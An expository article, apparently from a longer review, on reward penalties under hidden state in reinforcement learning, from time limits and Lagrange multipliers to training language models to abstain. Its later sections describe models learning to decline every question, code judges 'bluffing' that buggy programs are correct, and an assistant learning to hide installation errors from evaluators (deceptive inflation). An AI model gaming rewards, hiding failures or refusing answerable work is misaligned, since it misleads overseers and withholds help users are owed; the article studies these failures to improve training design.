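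The best policy in this grid does not need a clock, because the starting cell alone determines whether a goal is within reach. The missing clock corrupts only the learning process, and a learner that averages complete returns instead of bootstrapping would avoid this particular error.

In other tasks the best policy depends on the time left. In one, a car waits in a slow queue nine slots from an exit. At each step, staying in the queue advances the car one slot half the time, while overtaking advances it one slot 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. With nine steps left, staying in the queue reaches the exit in 0.2% of runs and overtaking does so in 13%. With plenty of time left, staying is safer. Agents with a clock learned to switch between the two, while agents without one learned a fixed mixture that varied with the random seed.

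In another example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for jumping into a trap and −1 on every later step, so it does best to jump on the last step. Pardo and colleagues conclude that an agent that cannot observe the time does best never to jump. This holds for deterministic policies, and without discounting it also holds for random policies if the run has at least three steps. In a two-step run, an agent that jumps with probability 0.5 at each step averages 0.25, which is more than the 0 it would get by never jumping.

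### Two repairs, and when each applies

If the deadline is part of the task, the designer should show the agent the remaining time. If the task has no natural end and the program stops runs only to restart them in varied situations, the learner should keep bootstrapping at the cut-off, adding the estimated value of the last state as it would on any other step. It should treat only real endings, such as a fall, as terminal.

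The two repairs teach different behaviour. The hopping robot with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall. The robot that bootstrapped at the cut-off trained on runs of only 200 steps, then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours. In the grid, the agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off always headed for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy when time is unlimited.

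The second repair also removed a problem with *experience replay*, in which the agent stores past steps and trains on them again. How often the agent is in a given situation when time runs out depends on its behaviour, so stored steps become misleading as its policy changes. Pardo and colleagues reproduced an earlier result in which storing more steps made learning in a gridworld much worse. When the agent bootstrapped at the cut-off, the number of stored steps hardly mattered.

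A hidden hazard that ends the run creates the same mixture of targets. If the hazard strikes at random on each visit, the average of those targets is the correct value. If it stays in the same place for the whole run, an agent that has already crossed safely should expect to do so again, and the average is too low. A designer can add a clock to the agent's observations but often cannot add the hazard.

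Pardo and colleagues also explain why many agents do well without a clock. The time limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, or the observations may hint at the time, as the distance travelled does. A network with memory can also keep track of time to some extent.

### A test for hidden state

A designer may not know that the observations omit something relevant. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that needs no list of the hidden states. The test compares two value estimates from TD(λ), a family of methods in which λ runs from 0, where the learner relies fully on its estimate for the next observation, to 1, where it averages complete returns. (This λ is not a Lagrange multiplier.) If each observation identifies the state, every λ gives the same estimate. The *λ-discrepancy*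 is the size of the difference between the estimates for two values of λ.

In the pole example, bootstrapping gives a value of 1,000, while averaging complete returns over all the steps of a run gives 500.5. The values differ because the robot cannot observe how much time remains. When it can, both methods give the same value at every step.

A maze used by Allen and colleagues shows why the gap appears. The first square is blue if the agent should go up at a later junction and red if it should go down. Suppose the colours are equally likely, the correct turn earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, rewards are not discounted and the agent always goes up. Complete returns give blue a value of 1 and red a value of 0. Bootstrapping gives both 0.5, because it estimates their values from the corridor and junction that follow, which look the same after either colour.

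Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is always zero in an MDP. In a POMDP, if it is above zero for even one policy, it is above zero for almost all of them, so a designer does not need a special policy to detect the problem. But the discrepancy can be zero even when the agent needs memory. In one of their examples, the agent sees two colours in turn and should go up only if they match. The expected reward after any single colour is zero, so the discrepancy is zero too. Slightly changing the starting probabilities makes it positive for almost all policies.

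The test can miss a hidden penalty for a simpler reason, which is that the hazard affects neither the agent's movement nor its observations. Suppose a square contains such a hazard in one run out of ten, and each step on the hazard carries a penalty of 100. Both methods then estimate an average penalty of 10 per visit, so the discrepancy is zero. Remembering past observations would not help the agent, because they contain no information about the hazard. Hao's pillars are close to this case, since the simulated arm passes through them.

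The test can also serve as a training signal. Allen and colleagues gave a network with memory two value estimators with different λ and trained the network to reduce the squared difference between them, alongside its ordinary objective. They compared this method with PPO, with and without memory, on four large tasks with 30 runs each: Battleship, a Pac-Man game with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, in which a rover with noisy sensors has to remember which rocks it has sampled. With the extra signal, the network learned faster and performed better at the end of training on all four.

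In the larger RockSample task, the ordinary agents quickly learned to leave the area at once for a reward of 10 and never improved. Agents trained with the extra signal did better on the same reward, so the ordinary agents had failed to learn a better policy, though an observer could mistake their behaviour for excessive caution about bad rocks. Adding a second value estimator without training the two to agree never gave the best results in the researchers' search over settings.

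### A penalty coefficient that moves during training

Safe reinforcement learning often replaces a fixed penalty with a limit. The designer asks for the highest return J among policies whose average cost C is at most d. The training program then maximises

J − m(C − d),

where m is the Lagrange multiplier. The term m(C − d) changes at a rate of C − d as m changes, so the program strengthens the penalty by raising m whenever the cost is above the limit. After each round of training it sets

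m ← max(0, m + K(C − d)),

where K is the multiplier's learning rate.

This update is slow because it adds up past violations. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the agent starts at that cost with a multiplier of m = 0. In each round, learning to earn more reward raises the cost by 10, while the penalty lowers it by 10m, so a multiplier of 1 would hold the cost steady. The table shows an idealised calculation with K = 0.02. The last two columns add 0.05 times the current excess cost to the multiplier.

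| Round | Cost, plain update | Multiplier | Cost, with extra term | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 35 | 0.20 | 35 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 47.4 | 1.01 | 36.9 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 42.8 | 1.81 | 30.7 | 1.28 |
| 7 | 24.6 | 2.00 | 26.0 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 24.1 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 25.6 | 0.01 | 24.8 | 0.99 |

With the plain update, the multiplier reaches the right value in round 3, but by then the cost is almost twice the limit of 25. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to it. The penalty is then twice as strong as it should be, and the cost falls nearly to zero. The cycle starts again by round 14.

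Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The multiplier lags behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is characteristic of a badly tuned controller that acts only on the accumulated error. Engineers call that accumulated part the *integral* term. A standard PID controller adds two more terms:

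- The *proportional* term depends on the current violation, so it rises as soon as the cost passes the limit and disappears as soon as the cost returns. This is the extra term in the table.
- The *derivative* term depends on how fast the cost is rising, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues set it to zero when the cost is falling, so that it never resists an improvement.

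The integral term is still necessary to hold the cost at the limit, because the proportional and derivative terms fall to zero once the cost settles there.

Stooke and colleagues show mathematically that the plain update makes the policy oscillate like a weight on a spring, and that the proportional term damps the oscillation. Their Safety Gym experiments used robots ranging from a point to a four-legged walker. In most environments, the plain update either produced oscillations or overshot the limit and settled slowly. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept the return high.

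Raising K also shrinks the swings. In the example above, quadrupling K roughly halves both the cycle length and the highest excess cost. The walking robot followed the same pattern, but its return fell at high K. The multiplier jumped between extremes from one round to the next, so in many rounds the agent learned almost nothing about the task. Adding the proportional term kept the multiplier fairly steady. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and made the cost approach the limit more slowly, which helps if someone is monitoring the system.

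The right controller settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the multiplier has to be ten times as large, and a controller with the old settings takes longer to reach that value. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part. Learning then looked nearly the same when they made the rewards ten times larger or ten times smaller.

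### Hidden hazards and a multiplier that keeps crossing a threshold

A hidden hazard can make the multiplier oscillate for a reason unrelated to lag. In the example of the fork with two routes, suppose the designer again allows hits on at most 7% of trips but now lets a multiplier set the penalty.

While the multiplier is below 120, the robot takes the direct route. Its hit rate of 10% is above the limit, so the multiplier rises. Above 120, the robot takes the detour, its hit rate drops to 5%, and the multiplier falls. Over many rounds, the robot alternates between the routes in proportions that meet the limit exactly. But a copy of the robot saved at any moment takes the same route on every trip, so the designer gets a robot that either breaks the limit or is more cautious than necessary, depending on when training stops.

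With a 3% limit, the same thing happens at a multiplier of 200. Successive saved copies of the robot's policy alternate between taking the detour and standing still, although the task, the reward and the limit are the same.

This calculation assumes that the robot switches completely to whichever route looks better. A policy that shifts its probabilities gradually could settle on the right mixture of routes, and a proportional term makes this more likely. The swings would also disappear if the robot could check the route first, since it could then complete its trips without risking a hit.

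### Newer ways to steady the multiplier

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, point out that the same violation may call for a large or a small change to the policy, depending on how sensitive the cost is to the network's weights. Suppose the cost is 10 above the limit. If a unit change in the weights, in the most effective direction, lowers the cost by 2, the weights have to move 5 units, but if it lowers the cost by only 0.5, they have to move 20. CSPO adds a correction that is proportional to the violation and inversely proportional to the square of this sensitivity. A setting α determines what fraction of the violation the correction is meant to remove in one step. The correction is zero whenever the agent meets the limit, so it doesn't change the solutions of the original problem.

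They compared it with 11 other methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. The table shows the return for five of the tasks, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | What the penalty depends on | Plain multiplier | PID multiplier | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | Hazards sensed by lidar | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |
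| CarGoal | Hazards sensed by lidar | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| Ant | Robot's own speed | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Hopper | Robot's own speed | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| HalfCheetah | Robot's own speed | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |

CSPO stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks but did not always earn the highest reward. On HalfCheetah, the FOCOPS method earned a reward of 2,871, well above CSPO's, at a cost of 20.3.

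The most surprising result is that PID control earned less than a third of the plain multiplier's return on the two navigation tasks, although Stooke and colleagues had found that it improved results on similar tasks. Their study used a policy with memory and a hand-tuned controller, while Belouadah and colleagues used a small network without memory. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Designers should test PID control on their own task before assuming it will help.

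Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for the speed tasks. On PointGoal, a larger α restored safety faster but temporarily reduced the reward. They suggest that designers who do not know which value to use divide the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit by the limit itself, with a maximum of 1. For example, a cost of 35 with a limit of 25 gives an α of 0.4.

A limit on the average cost lets an agent be reckless in one place if it is careful elsewhere. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore give each state its own limit and multiplier. There are too many states to list the multipliers in a table, so a neural network outputs them. Using a network makes the oscillation worse. Raising the multiplier near a hazard also raises it in safe places nearby, because the network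 generalises. Once the agent has learned to avoid a hazard, its data contain fewer examples of it, so the network can forget the penalty while the hazard is still there.

ALaM makes two changes. It adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, while the multiplier is still adjusting. It also calculates a target for each multiplier and trains the network to match it. The target is max(0, m + ρF), where m is the current multiplier, ρ is the weight on the squared penalty and F is the expected future cost from that state minus a tolerance of 0.1. With m = 1 and ρ = 5, a state with an expected cost of 0.5 gets a target of 3, and a completely safe state gets 0.5. Without the tolerance, no multiplier could fall, because expected costs are never negative.

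Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. An ordinary multiplier network oscillated severely, even on a swimming task where the penalty depended only on speed. PID control and an earlier squared-penalty method with a single multiplier reduced the swings but often lowered the return. ALaM was steadier and had the best overall balance of return and cost. When they kept the squared penalty but updated the network in the usual way, the oscillations grew again, so ALaM's different update method also contributes to its stability. Their proof of convergence assumes that the return and costs are bowl-shaped functions of the policy, which neural network policies do not guarantee.

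The trained multipliers also made physical sense. They rose around an obstacle as the robot's speed increased, since a faster robot needs more room to brake. At high speed, the ordinary network marked almost everything as dangerous. The policy can act on such distinctions only if they appear in its own observations.

Many penalty methods do nothing until the agent crosses the limit and then penalise it at full strength, which can make training unstable near the boundary. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) proposes IP3O, a method that keeps the penalty weight fixed and gives the agent an incentive to stay within the limit before it crosses. If x is the cost minus the limit, the penalty is x when the cost is above the limit and α(e^(x/α) − 1) when it is below. The second expression is negative, so it works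 as a small reward for staying clear of the limit, and it levels off at −α so that the agent gains little by being far more cautious than necessary.

With α = 0.5, the penalty's push towards lower cost is at full strength at the limit and falls to 5% of that when the cost is 1.5 below it. Hazra and colleagues claim that a large enough penalty weight gives exactly the same solution as the original problem. That cannot be right if the weight is larger than the ideal multiplier, because an agent exactly at the limit would still gain by lowering its cost further. With a weight ten times the ideal multiplier, the agent settles about 1.15 below the limit, which is a small loss when the limit is 25 and a large one when the limit is 2.

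On two speed tasks, α = 0.5 gave the best compliance with the limit, while α = 0.1 earned more reward but led to frequent violations. Hazra and colleagues nevertheless used 0.1 for the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, and they acknowledge that the policies often broke the limit there.

Relatively little is hidden from the robot in these multiplier and penalty studies. In the speed tasks, it senses its own movement, so it can observe the cause of the penalty. In the navigation tasks, the hazards are in new places in every run and the robot has only a coarse, lidar-like sensor, which gives it an incomplete picture but lets it sense a hazard before touching it. Oscillation in both groups of tasks shows that a changing multiplier can destabilise training even without a hidden hazard. None of these studies trained the same robot with and without its hazard sensor, a comparison that would show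 how much hidden state adds to the instability.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from records of past behaviour, for instance because trial and error would be dangerous. The agent may use the records to train a model of the environment and practise inside it, but the model can be badly wrong about actions that the records rarely contain. Training then favours the actions whose rewards the model overestimates, and the return in the model can rise while the true return collapses. The agent can't discover these errors because it can't try the actions in the real environment.

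Two methods from 2020 introduced penalties for this. MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, replaces the predicted reward r with

r − λu,

where u estimates how wrong the model may be about a state and action, and λ is a fixed weight. If u is large enough to cover the model's true error and λ is set suitably, the return in the penalised model is never higher than the true return, so the agent cannot be fooled into expecting too much. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, divides situations into known and unknown and ends the simulated run with a large penalty whenever the agent enters an unknown one.

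Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 1 and u = 0.1, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 3 and u = 1. The agent prefers the unfamiliar action until λ exceeds 2 / 0.9, or about 2.2. If the unfamiliar action's true reward is 3, a λ above this threshold reduces the agent's reward by 2 each time it faces this choice. If the true reward is −5, the same λ increases it by 6. The designer can't tell from the dataset which is true, and can't easily choose λ by testing agents in the real environment, because the reason for using a dataset was to avoid such tests.

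The penalty also accumulates. With λ = 2, a route of 50 steps with u = 0.1 at each step is penalised by 10 in total, even if every prediction along it is accurate. A long route through slightly unfamiliar places may therefore score worse than a short route with one highly uncertain step.

Hidden state creates a problem that no value of λ can solve. Suppose the records come from a driver who could see whether the direct route at the fork was safe and took the detour whenever it was not, but the agent cannot see this. Of the 1,000 recorded trips, about 900 took the direct route, and none of those resulted in a hit. Because the data include so many trips on the direct route, u is close to zero and the model values the route at 16. But the agent will also drive there on the days when the driver would have taken the detour, so with a penalty of 250 the true value is still −9.

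An uncertainty penalty protects the agent only from choices that are missing or rare in the records. These records contain plenty of direct trips but not the driver's reason for choosing them. The designer has to add that reason to the data or give the agent a way to look before it sets off.

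## Experiments with language models that cannot check their own answers

A language model is a neural network that writes text. The text it learned from may mention a particular person's birthday only once or never. If someone asks the model for that birthday during training, a program compares its answer with a reference answer and subtracts reward if the two differ. This is a hidden-state penalty because the program has access to the reference answer and the model does not.

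The model does have some evidence. Its *confidence*, the probability that the answer it would give is right, serves as its belief. Unlike Hao's robot arm, it can also say "I don't know". As with the robot that stands still at the fork, a designer has to choose the penalty so that the model declines when, and only when, it should.

### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses P. With confidence c, answering is worth

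c − (1 − c)P,

which is above zero when c is greater than P / (1 + P). To make the model answer only above a confidence of t, the designer should therefore set

P = t / (1 − t).

Chow derived this kind of rule in 1970 for recognition systems that may reject an input. It matches the G/q rule for tolerated risk, with an average gain of t and a risk of 1 − t. The last three columns below give the expected reward for answering.

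| Threshold t | Penalty P | Confidence 0.6 | Confidence 0.8 | Confidence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding this rule to test instructions, but lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. The formula gives 3, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses in its prompts. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 0.7 confident would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, although 0.7 is below the threshold.

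A designer can produce the same threshold by rewarding refusals instead of penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the model's confidence is above 0.75.

### Tests that reward guessing

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason why models hallucinate after the first stage of training, in which the models learn to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that rarely appears in the text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

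Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty, but most tests discourage this. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess made with 10% confidence has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, and the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second model scores 64 and the first scores 60. If each wrong answer lost a point, the second model would score 28.

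Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They want existing benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in each question, instead of leaving uncertainty to specialised tests. They accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which differs between applications. If the question states the threshold, a single model can be best at every threshold by adjusting its answers to match.

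Models from 2025 mostly did not respond to stated penalties for wrong answers. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer would be 1, 5, 25 or 100. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. If a correct answer scores 1 and the penalty is 100, a model that gets 10% wrong and the rest right averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, while declining every question would score 0. This suggests that a penalty has to be part of training to change behaviour.

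### Training with three rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Under the usual two-reward scheme, declining and answering wrongly both score −1, so the model learns nothing from a group that contains only those two. The third reward puts declining above the average in such a group, so the model learns to decline.

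They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on that set and three others. The table shows averages over the four sets. "Documents" means the model also received text from a search.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | None beyond the original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Two rewards | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
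| | Three rewards | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no documents | None beyond the original model | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Two rewards | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three rewards | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

With three rewards instead of two, Llama's rate of wrong answers fell by 28.9 points and its rate of right answers by 7.8 points, so about one in five of its extra refusals replaced a right answer. For Qwen, the share was about one in seven. Under a penalty of 1, declining scores better on average when an answer is more likely wrong than right, so a share of up to one in two would have been acceptable.

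Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining to answer, using Llama with documents on CRAG. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 moves the ideal confidence threshold for answering from 0.5 to 0.75. Wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%. Losing 6.1 points of right answers to avoid 3.6 points of wrong ones is worse overall if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but better if it does three times as much.

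Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in mathematics. They trained a Qwen 3.5 model with about 4 billion parameters on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% |

The first step avoided five wrong answers for each right answer it lost. The second step avoided one wrong answer for every seven right answers it lost, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

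### Models that decline everything

A higher penalty can also stop a model from answering questions it can solve. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, it got under 2% wrong but declined 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

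The run with a penalty of 10 nearly ended the same way. About 80 steps into training, the model was declining 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%. Early in training, a model often gets problems wrong that it will later solve. If it solves 80% of these problems, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average, so the model does better by declining.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on school mathematics with a model that was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. Answering everything beats declining everything when the penalty for a wrong answer is below 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.3. At a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering in the only run. At about 9, the model ended up declining at least 97% of problems in both runs. A model that could identify the problems it nearly always solves would still answer those.

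*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can get stuck when a model almost always abstains. If a model answers a question with probability a, the reward's influence on its choice to answer is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is one half and only about 0.001 when a is one in a thousand. A model that rarely answers is therefore unlikely to learn that answering would earn more reward. Designers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this pull is multiplied by the same factor, so it weakens too.

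The proof assumes that answering every question loses reward on average, that a limited signal shared across questions determines whether the model answers, and that declining is one of the model's actions during training. If each question had its own setting, training would approach the threshold rule. When questions share a signal, penalties on the hard questions also make the model less likely to answer the easy ones.

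Che and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a model of 7 billion parameters, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten updates. After more than 6,000 updates, it had partly recovered, to an average of 0.65.

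A designer watching the training curve could miss the collapse, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering. Tracking how often the model answers questions it can solve would reveal the collapse.

The learning algorithm can also change the penalty's effect. GRPO usually divides each answer's score by the spread of scores in its group. If a group has seven refusals and one wrong answer, the wrong answer is 2.65 standard deviations below average whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the spread grows in proportion to the penalty. A single right answer among seven refusals is 2.65 above. Once answers are rare, GRPO therefore trains the model to answer whenever its confidence is above 0.5, even if the designer wanted a threshold of 0.9.

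Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* avoided a collapse because its penalty was 1, which this division does not change, and because answering everything probably did not lose reward on its training questions. The second reason fits some of *TruthRL*'s results poorly. Without documents, Qwen trained with two rewards got 35% of CRAG questions right and 65% wrong, so answering everything would have lost reward. With three rewards it still answered a third of the questions, and about 74% of those answers were right. It may matter more that Che and colleagues made their model choose between answering and declining with its first word, and did not test refusals that a model phrases freely.

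### Limiting refusals

One remedy is to penalise unnecessary refusals. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tested this on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. With no penalty for refusing an answerable question, the model was best at recognising unanswerable ones, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply. A penalty of 0.5 recovered some of that accuracy, and a penalty of 1 recovered more. The designer has to know which questions are answerable, which is possible in training but often impossible afterwards.

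*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a method for training models that search for information, in which the reward for declining to answer depends on the question. An earlier version of the model, trained without the option to decline, provides an estimate p of the chance of answering correctly, and declining earns a base reward of 1 − p. The training program lowers this reward when the share of refusals in a batch exceeds the expected share, which is 40% if the average p is 0.6. Like a Lagrange multiplier, this adjustment responds to a measured rate and could lag in the same way.

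Che and colleagues instead train their model to answer every question and report a confidence. Once the model is in use, a separate rule withholds low-confidence answers. The reward for the reported confidence is 1 minus the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

On its own, this reward could lead a model to become less accurate and report lower confidence. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 gets an average reward of 0.79, while one that is right 10% of the time and reports 0.1 gets 0.91. Adding a reward of 2 for each right answer changes these averages to 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher. With this combined reward, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer in use rose from 47% to about 80%.

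Mohamadi and colleagues reached a different result. On MATH, they compared their penalty with training a model to state its confidence in words. The two methods did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but theirs did better when errors were penalized, especially when they were penalized heavily. Che and colleagues instead read confidence from the network's internal activity, so the two studies tested different kinds of confidence report. It remains unclear which approach is better for a given model.

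A refusal also matters less if another model can take the question. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each logic puzzle first to a model trained with a penalty of 10 and then, each time a model refused, to the next of four models trained with penalties of 5, 2, 1 and 0. The chain solved 88.1% of the puzzles in an average of 2.2 attempts. Asking a single model the same question again can also help, because it reasons differently each time. This raised the accuracy of a model trained with a penalty of 1 from 77.5% to 92.5%.

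### A grader that cannot check one of the answers

In the experiments so far, the training program has had access to the right answer. In the code-judging task from the opening section, the grader cannot confirm the verdict "correct". To simulate faults that tests miss, Bottman and Oblomkov give this verdict a fixed reward b without checking it. The verdict "buggy" gets a reward r only if the model also supplies an input that exposes a fault.

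If the model finds a working input with probability p, reporting the bug earns pr on average, so honest reporting is rewarded more than calling the program correct when pr is greater than b. One model found a working input 73.5% of the time, so with b = 0.6, r would have to be above 0.82. When pr/b was 0.95, both code models ended up calling nearly every buggy program correct. When it was 2, both kept reporting bugs and judged correct programs about as well as before training.

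At a ratio of 3, the two models also rejected more working programs. The share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80% and 74% at the start of training to 45% and 52% at the end. This happened because training on one kind of program changed the verdicts on the other, which is similar to the cause Che and colleagues describe. A designer can therefore set the reward for honesty too high as well as too low.

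Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether honest verdicts survived because the model improved. On a logic task with the same structure, they compared a real check with random rewards that had the same initial average. In nine pairs of runs with a ratio below 1, the model stayed honest in five runs with the real check and none with random rewards. With the real check, the model produced valid evidence increasingly often during training, which could raise pr above b before honest verdicts disappeared.

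Starting with a generous reward for evidence and cutting it later seems to work better than using the lower reward from the start. On the harder version of the logic task, models trained the first way ended 78–82% honest, while models trained the second way ended 20–47% honest.

The bluffing models still had the relevant information. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to tell the two kinds of logic problem apart. Once the model was bluffing, it gave both kinds the same verdict, but the same classifier still ranked the problem of one kind above the problem of the other in 92–99% of pairs.

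### Judgements made from a partial view

When no program can check a model's work, people often judge it, and they may see only part of it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse a common method that learns a reward from people's choices between two pieces of work. They assume that people choose whichever seems better from what they can see, with some random error. Training then favours the policy that looks best to them, even if another policy is better.

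Let J be a policy's true value and J_obs the value it appears to have. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which evaluators overestimate its work, counting zero when they do not, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a larger E⁺ than the truly best policy and looks better than it. A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a smaller E⁻ than the truly best policy and is actually worse, because it gives up real value to make its work visible.

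Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It looks better than the truly best policy while being worse, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view.

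In the log-file example from the opening section, the assistant can install software or skip the step. We assume, for illustration, that half of installations succeed, and that a success is worth 10, a failure with an error message −4, a failure with the message hidden −6 (because the user finds out later), and skipping the installation 0. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the evaluator assigns probability h to a hidden failure and 1 − h to a skipped installation.

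| Policy | True value | Apparent value, h = 0.2 | Apparent value, h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Install and hide errors | 2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Skip | 0 | −1.2 | −4.8 |

The assistant learns to hide errors when the evaluator is trusting, but not when h is above two thirds. But a suspicious evaluator can cause overjustification. Suppose another installation always succeeds and prints nothing by default. It is worth 10, or 7 if the assistant produces a long log that nobody wants to read. An evaluator who thinks that silence means success only half the time values a silent log at 5, so the assistant learns to produce the long one. In a language model, this would look like needless explanation.

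Lang and colleagues tried to correct for the evaluator's limited view by including a model of the evaluator's beliefs in the training. In small simulations, this found the best policy in three of four cases where the ordinary method had failed. In the fourth, the two kinds of successful installation look identical, so it is impossible to infer from the evaluator's choices between logs how much the evaluator minds hidden errors.

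### Penalties on answers that reward models disagree about

People cannot judge every answer during training, so designers train a *reward model*, a network that predicts people's judgements, and use its score as the reward. As in offline learning, training then favours unusual answers that the reward model overrates. One remedy is to train an *ensemble* of several reward models and apply another uncertainty penalty, subtracting w times the spread of their scores from the average.

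An example with made-up scores shows what the weight w does.

| Answer | Average score | Spread | Reward at w = 0 | Reward at w = 1 | Reward at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −2.1 |
| Ordinary and good | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the penalty weight is below 0.6, the model learns to give the unusual answer, which may be excellent or exploit an error in the reward models. Between 0.6 and 4, it learns to give the ordinary answer. Above 4, it learns to decline, because all the reward models agree about a refusal. None of the training experiments described above varied such a weight, so the calculation shows only how quality could fall at either extreme.

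A penalty on disagreement between reward models cannot correct a mistake they all share, whatever its weight. If every evaluator judged installations from the log, every reward model would learn to give high rewards for a log without errors. The models would then give similar rewards to an assistant that hides its failures, so the penalty would vanish. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap judgements from partial views with a few expensive ones from evaluators who see everything, which would supply the missing information.
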